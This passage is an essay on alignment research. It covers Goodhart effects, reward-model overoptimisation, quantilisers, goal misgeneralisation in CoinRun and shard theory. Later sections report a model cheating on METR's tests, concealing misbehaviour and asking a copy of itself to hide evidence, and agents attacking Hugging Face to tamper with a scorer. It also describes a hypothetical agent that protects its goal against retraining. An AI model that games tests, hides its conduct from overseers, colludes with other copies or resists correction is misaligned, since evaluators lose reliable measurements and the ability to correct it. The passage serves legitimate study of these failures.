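Another reply said the mistake lies in which cases the argument covers. The argument begins with questions that have objective answers, which should exclude plans that grind the diamond into dust, but its surprising conclusion is about exactly such unclear cases. If they are included, it was never plausible that designers could always find a predictor that helped with the next case. This seems right, and it makes the argument much weaker as a case against ELK, which covers only clear questions.

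The paper anticipates the proposal of a reporter that knows when to stop. It argues that this would itself require knowledge of people's values, and gives the example of a plan for robotic surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because it can no longer digest any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog would have done no harm, and nobody would mind a mirror-imaged diamond. Which changes go too far therefore depends on what people value in the thing, and someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could not include a warning about them in the labels.

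A critic accepted that some cases would remain unclear, but thought a set of cases around the labelled examples was certainly safe, such as those whose answers follow logically from the labels. The repeated procedure could stop at the edge of that set. A diamond maximiser that stayed inside it could make ordinary diamond from carbon-12 and avoid everything the reporter classified as ambiguous, including carbon-14 diamond. It might make less diamond than its designers would have accepted.

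## What strong optimisation does to an approximate measure of X

Jewellers often test a stone with a pocket device that measures how well it conducts heat. Diamond conducts heat far better than glass or cubic zirconia, so for years these testers were almost always right. In the late 1990s, manufacturers began selling gem-quality silicon carbide, known as moissanite, which conducts heat well enough to pass many of these tests. The testers still worked as designed, but nobody had considered moissanite when choosing the test. An optimiser trying to produce as many passing stones as possible would look for materials like this.

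A detector's accuracy in testing applies to cases like the test cases, but a search selects the cases the detector rates highest. Suppose one design in 10,000 is a fake that the detector rates above every real diamond. An inspector who checks designs at random will rarely see one. A search that keeps the highest-rated design has a 0.1% chance of choosing a fake from ten designs and a 63% chance from 10,000. It is almost certain to choose one from 100,000.

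*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before optimisation, the system produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a score for an irrelevant feature, and the third output has enough of that feature to earn the highest reward. If the feature scores 1 for the third output and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

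Optimisation multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. With λ at 0.1, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.82, mainly because the system produces the first output instead of the second. With λ at 0.01, the system produces the third output almost every time, and average quality falls to 0.40.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

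In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways optimising a measure can break its connection to the goal. They expand on an earlier classification by Garrabrant and acknowledge that the categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed.

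A *regressional* effect comes from noise in the measure. If an agent weighs 1,000 stones on a noisy scale and keeps the one with the highest reading, that stone is probably heavy, but its reading is probably also too high. Any inexact measure has this effect. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to deal with, because an agent that knows how noisy its scale is can use Bayes' theorem to correct for it.

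An *extremal* effect occurs when optimisation leads to conditions unlike those in which people checked the measure. For example, designers might estimate a furnace's diamond output from the methane it consumes, using a straight line that fits the small flows they tested. At larger flows, more of the carbon may come out as soot, so the line no longer fits. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*. They distinguish it from a *change in regime*, in which the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design limit.

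A *causal* effect occurs when the agent's own action breaks the connection between the measure and X. Vaults with more diamond tend to have more guards, so the number of guards is a fair guide to the amount of diamond. An agent that hires guards raises the measure without adding any diamond. Rigging a scale's display likewise raises the reading without adding any weight.

An *adversarial* effect involves somebody else with different goals. If dealers know that a diamond maximiser buys any stone that passes the heat test, they can sell it moissanite. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the supposed case of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

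### Normal errors and heavy-tailed errors

The harm a noisy measure does depends on how often its errors are very large. Suppose first that the measure is M = X + E, where the true amount X and the error E are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1). Since X and E have the same distribution, each accounts for half of M on average, so the expected X for a candidate with measure M is M/2.

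The highest M among 1,000 candidates is about 4.6 on average, so the chosen candidate has an expected X of about 2.3. A perfect measure would find one with 3.2. The agent gets only half of what the measure seems to promise, but selection still helps, and with a million candidates the expected X rises to 3.4. More generally, the expected X is

M × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(E))

A noisier measure lowers the expected X, but a higher M still means more X.

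Correcting for noise can change which candidate an agent chooses if some measurements are less reliable than others. A reading of 4 with an error variance of 1 gives an expected X of 2, while a reading of 5 with an error variance of 4 gives only 1.

The result changes if the error E has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, P(E > x) × e^(tx) grows without limit as x grows, for every t above zero. An example is an error that is positive as often as negative and whose size exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x of at least 1.

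| Candidates | Normal error: typical best M | Expected X | Heavy-tailed error: typical best M | Expected X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 90 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the best M keeps rising, but almost all of it comes from error, and the expected X falls back towards its average of 0. The error's larger variance, 3 instead of 1, doesn't explain this fall, because a normal error with a variance of 3 would still give an expected X of 1.6 for the best of 1,000 and 2.4 for the best of a million.

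Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. They considered candidates whose measure exceeds a threshold, and let the threshold rise. If the error is independent of X and has a sufficiently heavier tail, their expected X returns to the average over all candidates. If the error's tail is light enough and X has no upper limit, their expected X grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model and finds that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than X's, the measure and X can be negatively correlated among the candidates with the highest measure.

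Whether the measure's error is independent of X matters as much as how heavy the error's tail is. Kwa and his co-authors describe a measure that is exact when X is above 1 or below −1, but has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 in between. The measure is right on average for every value of X, and its errors have light tails. But the highest readings come almost entirely from candidates whose X is no more than 1.

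Developers often try to limit such errors by penalising a language model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. With the error shown in the table, a system could raise its average reading by 100 by choosing a plan with a reading above a million once in every 10,000 choices. The KL divergence would be only about 0.005 bits, because the system behaves as before in every other case.

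They then checked two open *reward models*, networks that learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Most of the tests suggested that the rewards had light tails. When they searched for high-scoring text, they found only modest gains, from extremely improbable strings. But the search covered a tiny share of all possible texts, and they thought the models' errors probably did depend on quality.

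### Optimising against a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as a system optimises harder against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

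They used two methods. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it rates highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn more proxy reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold reward R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

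The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. In both cases, the gold reward first rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold reward would peak at about 1,400 answers and lose its whole gain at about 200 billion answers. Gao and his co-authors chose the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

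Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold rewards, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement. In this set-up, a KL penalty did no better than stopping training early.

Independent, normally distributed noise could not have caused the decline, because the gold reward would then rise whenever the proxy reward did. Gao and colleagues attributed it mainly to extremal effects. For instance, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and continue to do so after extra length stops helping. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment could not detect cases where people themselves preferred the wrong answer.

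*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest gold reward each proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. The fit was very good, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did almost as well. Under their theory, which assumes that the true rewards are normally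 distributed, the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

More data may help most if it covers the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the proxy's accuracy on high-quality answers is what matters, rather than its average accuracy. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that reward models that give a single score can't reliably tell excellent answers from good ones. It favours *rubrics*, which score an answer separately on several stated criteria. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback also slows over-optimisation, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each further round helps less.

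*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a severe case, in which the proxy reward rose as researchers trained a model on legal reasoning, but the model's answers became less accurate. On 320 new questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy had already fallen from 50% to 33% between two early checkpoints, with a KL divergence of less than 0.01, so staying close to the original model gave little protection. But the proxy's correlation with the true reward was near zero for much of the training, so this case is better evidence about optimising a bad measure than about optimising a good one too strongly.

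Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy which adds the same constant to every true reward still ranks all outputs correctly. Similarly, an agent could still pick the heaviest stone using a scale that reads one kilogram too high for every stone. The paper also reports that, under other conditions, the true reward can fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

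If the true amount does peak, a weaker optimiser can do better than a stronger one. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under the conditions in which a highly capable system causes a catastrophe, random behaviour is harmless and a system with limited abilities can be valuable. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the world. To make the goal safe at full capability, the designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Relying on limited abilities instead requires knowing where to set the limit, and in the real world the designers have no gold model with which to locate the peak.

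### Robust detectors and doubt about the definition

Image classifiers offer some hope that detectors can withstand a search. A search can find changes to a cat picture that are too small for people to notice but make an ordinary classifier label it a dog. Researchers can make a classifier more robust by also training it on these altered pictures with the correct labels. If a search changes a cat picture until the robust classifier labels it a dog, the result tends to look like a dog to people too. By analogy, a diamond maximiser with a robust detector might make diamonds.

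This is progress against one kind of failure. But robustness usually covers only limited changes to an image, and an agent that can build new objects has far more options than that. Robustness also often reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures. Appearance is enough for an image classifier, which only has to recognise pictures that look like dogs, but a stone that looks like diamond may be moissanite. The detector could also be too narrow and recognise only stones cut like gems. An agent using it would make a great deal of diamond, but less than it could.

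A detector could also report its uncertainty, so that the agent prefers stones that are clearly diamond. Whether this works depends on how the agent uses that uncertainty. Suppose three detectors estimate that plan A makes 10, 10 and 9 kg of diamond, and that plan B makes 100, 0 and 0 kg. An agent that averages the estimates chooses plan B, which has the higher average at 33 kg, even though two of the three detectors estimate that it makes no diamond. An agent that compares the lowest estimate for each plan chooses A.

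A drawback of such pessimism is that a single detector can veto a new form of diamond it fails to recognise. Pessimism also doesn't help with mistakes that all the detectors share, which are likely if they learned from the same labels. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which pessimism or groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation, including one in which the problem was not eliminated. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a related method based on worst-case *regret*, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best one available. Regret includes the reward lost through too much caution, but the designers still have to choose how much error to guard against.

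### Making ten paperclips

Designers could set a smaller goal, such as making ten paperclips, which seems to give the agent no reason to turn the Earth into factories. If its utility is 1 when at least ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, an agent that maximises expected utility will maximise the probability that at least ten exist.

Suppose each clip has a 1% chance of being faulty. If the agent makes ten clips, the probability that all ten are good is 90.4%. An eleventh raises the probability of at least ten good clips to 99.5%, and a twelfth to 99.98%. No number of clips raises it to 100%. Since nothing else affects the agent's utility, it keeps making clips, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps adding protection to its camera. If the goal were exactly ten good clips, the agent would stop making them, but it could keep counting them, building better instruments to inspect them and guarding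 them from thieves.

The designers could penalise effort. If they subtracted 0.001 units of utility for each clip, the agent would stop at twelve, because a thirteenth would add only about 0.0002 before the penalty. But the designers would then have to measure effort too. An agent penalised only for clips it made itself could get somebody else to make the rest.

Or they could build a *satisficer*, which accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 99% chance of success. Making eleven clips would qualify, but so would converting a city into factories, and a satisficer has no reason to prefer the smaller plan. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, adds that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that can be a very effective way to reach the target.

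Kwa and colleagues note that selecting everything above a threshold could also describe a satisficer that picks an acceptable plan at random. A low threshold would do little harm, but designers who wanted a lot of diamond would have to set a high one. If the measure's errors were heavy-tailed, most of the plans that passed the high threshold would pass because of error.

### Quantilisers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantiliser*, a design that avoids choosing the most extreme plan. It starts with a distribution γ over actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks these by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probabilities in proportion to γ. If q is 0.01, it chooses from the best 1% of what a person might do.

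This limits the damage from anything the utility function leaves out. If an action has probability γ(a) under the trusted distribution, its probability under the quantiliser is at most γ(a)/q. Therefore, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of γ

If one human plan in a million would destroy the factory, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which plan is dangerous. A maximiser has no such limit and might choose the dangerous plan every time.

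This caution helps in the heavy-tailed example. If γ generates the candidates, the top 1% by measured amount have an average X of about 1, compared with 0.04 for the best of a million. With normal errors the quantiliser does worse than the maximiser, averaging 1.9 instead of 3.4, and designers usually won't know which kind of error they have.

The bound also weakens with repeated decisions. If an agent quantilises ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a disastrous sequence of actions can become up to 10^10 times as likely as under γ, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilisers also depend heavily on γ, and one avoids handing its work to a maximiser only if that is very unlikely under γ.

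The forum post *when to use quantilization* examines when quantilising makes sense. The original guarantee assumes that whatever the reward function leaves out can only make an action worse. It also assumes that people have accounted for the mistakes they often make, though they may forget rarer ones. If ordinary actions can have large hidden benefits as well as harms, the bound on harm is not enough to show that quantilising is the best choice.

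One critic argued that a quantiliser is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimiser that can choose only among strategies short enough to describe in log₂(1/q) bits. For the top millionth, the limit is about 20 bits. A smaller q therefore allows more optimisation but gives less protection. A larger q keeps the agent closer to what people already do, so if the factory's operators would almost never plan to make a tonne of diamond, the quantiliser would seldom make that much either.

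## Which quantity a trained system ends up pursuing

A quantiliser ranks its options with a utility function that its designers wrote, but engineers who train a neural network choose a training signal instead. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters until its behaviour scores well on that signal. Afterwards the engineers have to find out what the network pursues, if it pursues anything. The network may pursue the signal itself, the task the signal was meant to measure, or something that happened to accompany both during training.

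### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and scores 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on computer-generated levels in which the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

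The reward function was correct throughout, but in every training level, moving right earned as much reward as getting the coin and was apparently easier to learn. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend.

An agent that only runs to the right still picks up coins in its path, so researchers need a baseline. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

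Those 100,000 levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. Shah and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. The same remedy worked more slowly in a maze where agents had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner. They kept relying on the location until the cheese was spread over quite a large area during training.

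In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent's preference for colour came from the inductive bias of the learning method.

A means to the reward can also become a goal. In one game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers changed the game to have twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, although half were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

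### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that it is therefore a mistake to say these agents wanted reward and were wrong about where to find it. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't working out how to get the button pressed, the update doesn't strengthen that kind of reasoning.

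The robot may later learn what the button does and consider pressing it. But pressing it would strengthen the robot's tendency to press it again, and the robot would gradually stop clearing up. A robot that already cares about clearing up would predict this and leave the button alone. It would ignore the delusion box for the same reason.

Turner argued that training selects agents that seek reward no more strongly than agents that seek anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded object is the only red one in training, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Turner was replying to the common objection that training should produce agents that want reward, because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet most people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

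Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner pointed out that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

*Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between success metrics, which guide an agent's learning, and target states, which its actions aim at. If an agent stops learning when training ends, only its target states matter from then on, because all it does is choose actions. People keep learning while they act, so both matter for them.

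In 2025 Turner conceded that he had overlooked the fact that language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already reason about how to earn it, and the updates could strengthen that reasoning. Training on varied tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, could strengthen it further, because the tasks require different skills but would all reinforce reasoning about how to score well. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that prefers reward to finishing the task.

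### Training an agent to value diamonds

Turner also described how engineers might train an AI that makes many diamonds. The network would first learn to predict a large amount of data about the world and to imitate people, including people who fetch diamonds. By then it should contain a concept of diamond.

The engineers would reward the network for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. Few of its existing concepts other than "diamond" would separate the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, so the updates should tie its behaviour to that concept. This has to happen early, before the network has learned enough about its training to earn reward while pursuing something else.

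The tasks would then become harder, with a diamond at the end of each maze or game of chess. The engineers would also offer gambles, such as a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. They would reward the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average, and penalise the safe choice, which would push the agent towards maximising the expected number of diamonds.

Eventually the agent could predict how further training would change it. If diamonds still dominated its decisions, it would reject any change it expected to lead to fewer diamonds, and so would protect its goal. In Turner's story the AI then kills everyone. He accepts this outcome because he is only asking whether training can give an AI a chosen goal.

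The engineers don't have to specify a crystal structure or a minimum purity, because the agent steers towards typical diamonds as its network represents them. Turner doesn't expect it to look for objects that fool its concept of diamond, because it would judge a plan to find them by whether that plan leads to diamonds. He accepts that it might sometimes choose such an object by accident, and an agent that compares a huge number of plans could do so often.

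Nate Soares of MIRI objected in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that a robot trained only around diamonds would never learn to think well. He argued that harder tasks would teach it to think, but would also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Turner answered that his plan included hard tasks, and that he expected the agent to have other goals besides diamonds.

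Soares also expected the agent to acquire related goals, such as obtaining glittering things or stones with a particular cut, or being near a diamond. Turner agreed that this was one of the main ways the plan could fail, but thought fairly simple measures might prevent it. The CoinRun results partly support him, since changing 2% of the levels largely broke a false connection. But those researchers already knew which connection to break. Engineers who penalised the agent for approaching sapphires and chairs but forgot moissanite might produce an agent that valued moissanite as much as diamond.

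Mistakes in the rewards could have the same effect, just as mislabelled cases could favour the human simulator in the SmartVault. In response to a similar criticism, Turner said that the rewards don't have to be perfect, as long as the updates build the right concept into the agent.

The two disagreed most about what happens when the agent examines its own goals. Soares gave the example of people who could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one but could still drop a nuclear bomb. If they noticed the inconsistency, they might start to care more about distant victims or less about nearby ones, and the impulse that feels strongest now may not be the one that survives. Turner replied that an agent whose decisions depended mainly on diamonds would judge any proposed new goal by how many diamonds it led to. One commenter thought that the goals most closely tied to planning,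 such as gaining power, would have the advantage. The agent might then see its attraction to diamonds as something like a passing urge for ice cream, though none of the three had an experiment that tested these ideas.

Soares added that the original problem asked for an AI that definitely maximises one simple thing, so building an AI that makes a fair amount of diamond while also pursuing other things would not solve it. Turner accepted that he wasn't solving that problem, but considered it badly chosen, because he thinks an agent that maximises a single quantity is unnatural and extremely hard to produce.

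### Goals given in words

People usually use words to tell a language model what to do. When a user asks for as much diamond as possible, the model has to fill in everything the request leaves out.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models had made one part of the problem much easier than MIRI's writers had expected. An instruction can fail because it doesn't express what the speaker wants or because the listener doesn't want to follow it, and according to Barnett, MIRI had expected both failures to be hard to prevent. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, which he called fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

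GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, mostly did what people meant and could usually distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett concluded that, because designers could ask the model, they would soon have a usable counting rule for human values, about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

In the dispute over smiling faces, Yudkowsky and his defenders both replied that the hard part is making an AI prefer what people want, not making it understand what they want. Yudkowsky added that human wishes are harder to get into an AI's preferences than one simple thing, because they contain so much detail.

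A defender of Barnett's view could say that nobody has to specify the detail any more, because "ask the language model what is good" is a very short instruction. One critic argued that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is equally short and solves nothing. Another commenter answered that a stranger on the phone lacks context and can't follow a more intelligent system's reasoning, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its world model.

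That answer deals with ignorance, but a language model's approval is still a proxy that strong optimisation could exploit. Another participant thought current models do care about people's preferences, and that the main question is whether they would still care under much stronger optimisation.

More recent evidence supports both sides. Turner has written that alignment now looks much easier to him than it did in mid-2022, and that training a model to follow instructions has far-reaching effects. But models also break rules they appear to understand.

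### Pursuing the score

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to deal with this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026. It wanted to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a person, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

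METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts a model as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
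|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The estimate of 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones.

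The first row measures how well the model solves tasks, while the last measures how well it gets them marked as solved. If the model had pursued only real solutions, the two measurements would be almost the same.

METR also saw the model conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. The model seems to have had some idea that people would object, so understanding the rules was apparently not enough to make it follow them. METR cautions that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have reduced the cheating. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this changed none of its conclusions.

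A more serious case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others joined to get the solution to a particular task.

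The behaviour of these agents doesn't necessarily mean that they valued their score above everything else. Turner distinguishes between finding an unintended way to get a high score and pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. A program that returns memorised answers instead of calculating them is an unintended solution, but it doesn't interfere with the signal. Before the July incident, he regarded almost all the reported cases as unintended solutions. He also cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

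An agent that tries to tamper with a scorer is closer to pursuing the reward signal. But the scorer in a test may not be what produced the reward in training, and the agent may want to pass the test for some other reason.

Written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. A model that writes that it should do something "to get a higher reward" may value reward itself or see it as a means to something else. It may also be using the word loosely for doing well, or repeating a phrase common in texts about AI. Turner proposed a clearer test, which nobody gave the agents in July. In this test, a system chooses repeatedly between more reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without more reward. Turner would count it as a reward-seeker if, among other conditions, it chose the reward more than 70% of the time in many different situations.

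### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

An observer who wants to infer an agent's goal from what it does can use Bayes' theorem:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

In the original CoinRun levels, an agent whose goal is to get the coin behaves the same way as an agent whose goal is to move right. An observer who starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely will therefore still think so, however many of these levels they watch.

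Moving the coin helps distinguish the two goals. Suppose an agent that wants coins misses 5% of them, while an agent that only wants to move right misses 45%. Each miss then multiplies the odds that the agent wants to move right, rather than get the coin, by nine, and two misses multiply them by 81. Getting the coin is much weaker evidence, since it multiplies the odds in favour of the coin goal by only about 1.7 (95/55).

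Testing a system in new situations can't distinguish every pair of goals. Langosco and colleagues cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh on two reasons why observers can't identify a goal. The first is that some goals differ only in scale. An agent that maximises grams of diamond behaves exactly like one that maximises kilograms, so this ambiguity is harmless. The second is that some goals produce the same behaviour in every situation observed so far but would produce different behaviour elsewhere, which new tests can reveal.

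Observers also have to assume that the agent is competent. Otherwise, they can't distinguish success at one goal from failure at its opposite, as Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in a 2018 paper. The assumption seems safe for the trained CoinRun agents because they reliably finished their training levels.

With that assumption, researchers can design situations in which X and its proxies separate. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end instead of simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels with an end wall that agents could walk through. The table compares what each goal predicts with what the agents did:

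| Goal | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | End wall that agents can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Stops at the wall |
| Move right | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Passes through the wall |
| *What the agents did* | Went to the end | Usually went to the end | Passed through in all 114 cases where they reached it |

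Of these three goals, only "move right" fits every column. But the researchers could test only the goals they had thought of. Similarly, the designers of a diamond maximiser could check whether it prefers diamonds to photographs of them and to moissanite, and still fail to test it against a material that nobody has made yet.

The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a good deal about the evaluation. METR warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour would then be consistent with both a model that follows its instructions and one that hides its misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI avoids training its models against their written reasoning, since such training would push them to hide their intentions.

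Researchers can also examine the network itself, for example with probes. The CoinRun agents had two parts, a *critic* that estimated how much reward to expect and an *actor* that chose the moves. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

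This confirmed that the agent had not learned to value the coin. But the critic's estimates didn't match the agent's goal either, because they were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, and the actor went straight through it. So a researcher who finds a variable for diamond inside a network also has to check whether it affects the network's actions, for instance by changing it and observing the result.

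### Systems without a single maximised quantity

The actor and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin, even though they were parts of the same agent. So there may be no single quantity that a trained system maximises.

Every system, even a rock, trivially maximises some quantity, because we can define a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. A goal is useful as an explanation only if it is simple enough that we can use it to predict what the system will do next.

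Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They compared how probable a system's path through a small grid would be if the system were trying to reach some square, and if it were following a rule without a goal. For a path that led efficiently to where the goal had been during training, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the system had a goal, even though the goal was wrong. The probability was 0.07 for a system that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The test works when researchers can list the possible goals, here one for each square, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

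Language models fit the picture of a maximiser less well. A participant in the discussion of Barnett's post pointed out that the model only outputs probabilities for the next piece of text. Programmers decide how to choose from these and what to do with the result, so any agency may belong to the whole setup rather than the model alone. The dependence on wording that METR suspects would also be evidence against a single fixed goal. If a system maximised one quantity, rephrasing a task without changing the available options or their results would probably not change its behaviour much.

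Turner instead proposes that training produces many separate influences on behaviour, which he calls *shards*, each active in certain situations. An agent might have one shard for approaching diamonds it can see and another for acquiring them at a distance. It might then walk over to look at a nearby diamond and miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred others, which a diamond maximiser would not do.

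But Turner doesn't expect a highly capable agent to stay this way. In his story, the agent notices that it could satisfy all its shards better by coordinating them, so it merges them into a single utility function that combines diamonds, power and whatever else it values. How the shards combine matters as much as which is strongest. If the agent simply added up weighted amounts of diamond and staples, it might make only staples because they took less energy, like the agent that made silicon crystals although it thought its designers probably meant carbon. Turner expects something more like trade, in which each shard gets the resources that suit it best, so one comet might become diamonds and another staples.
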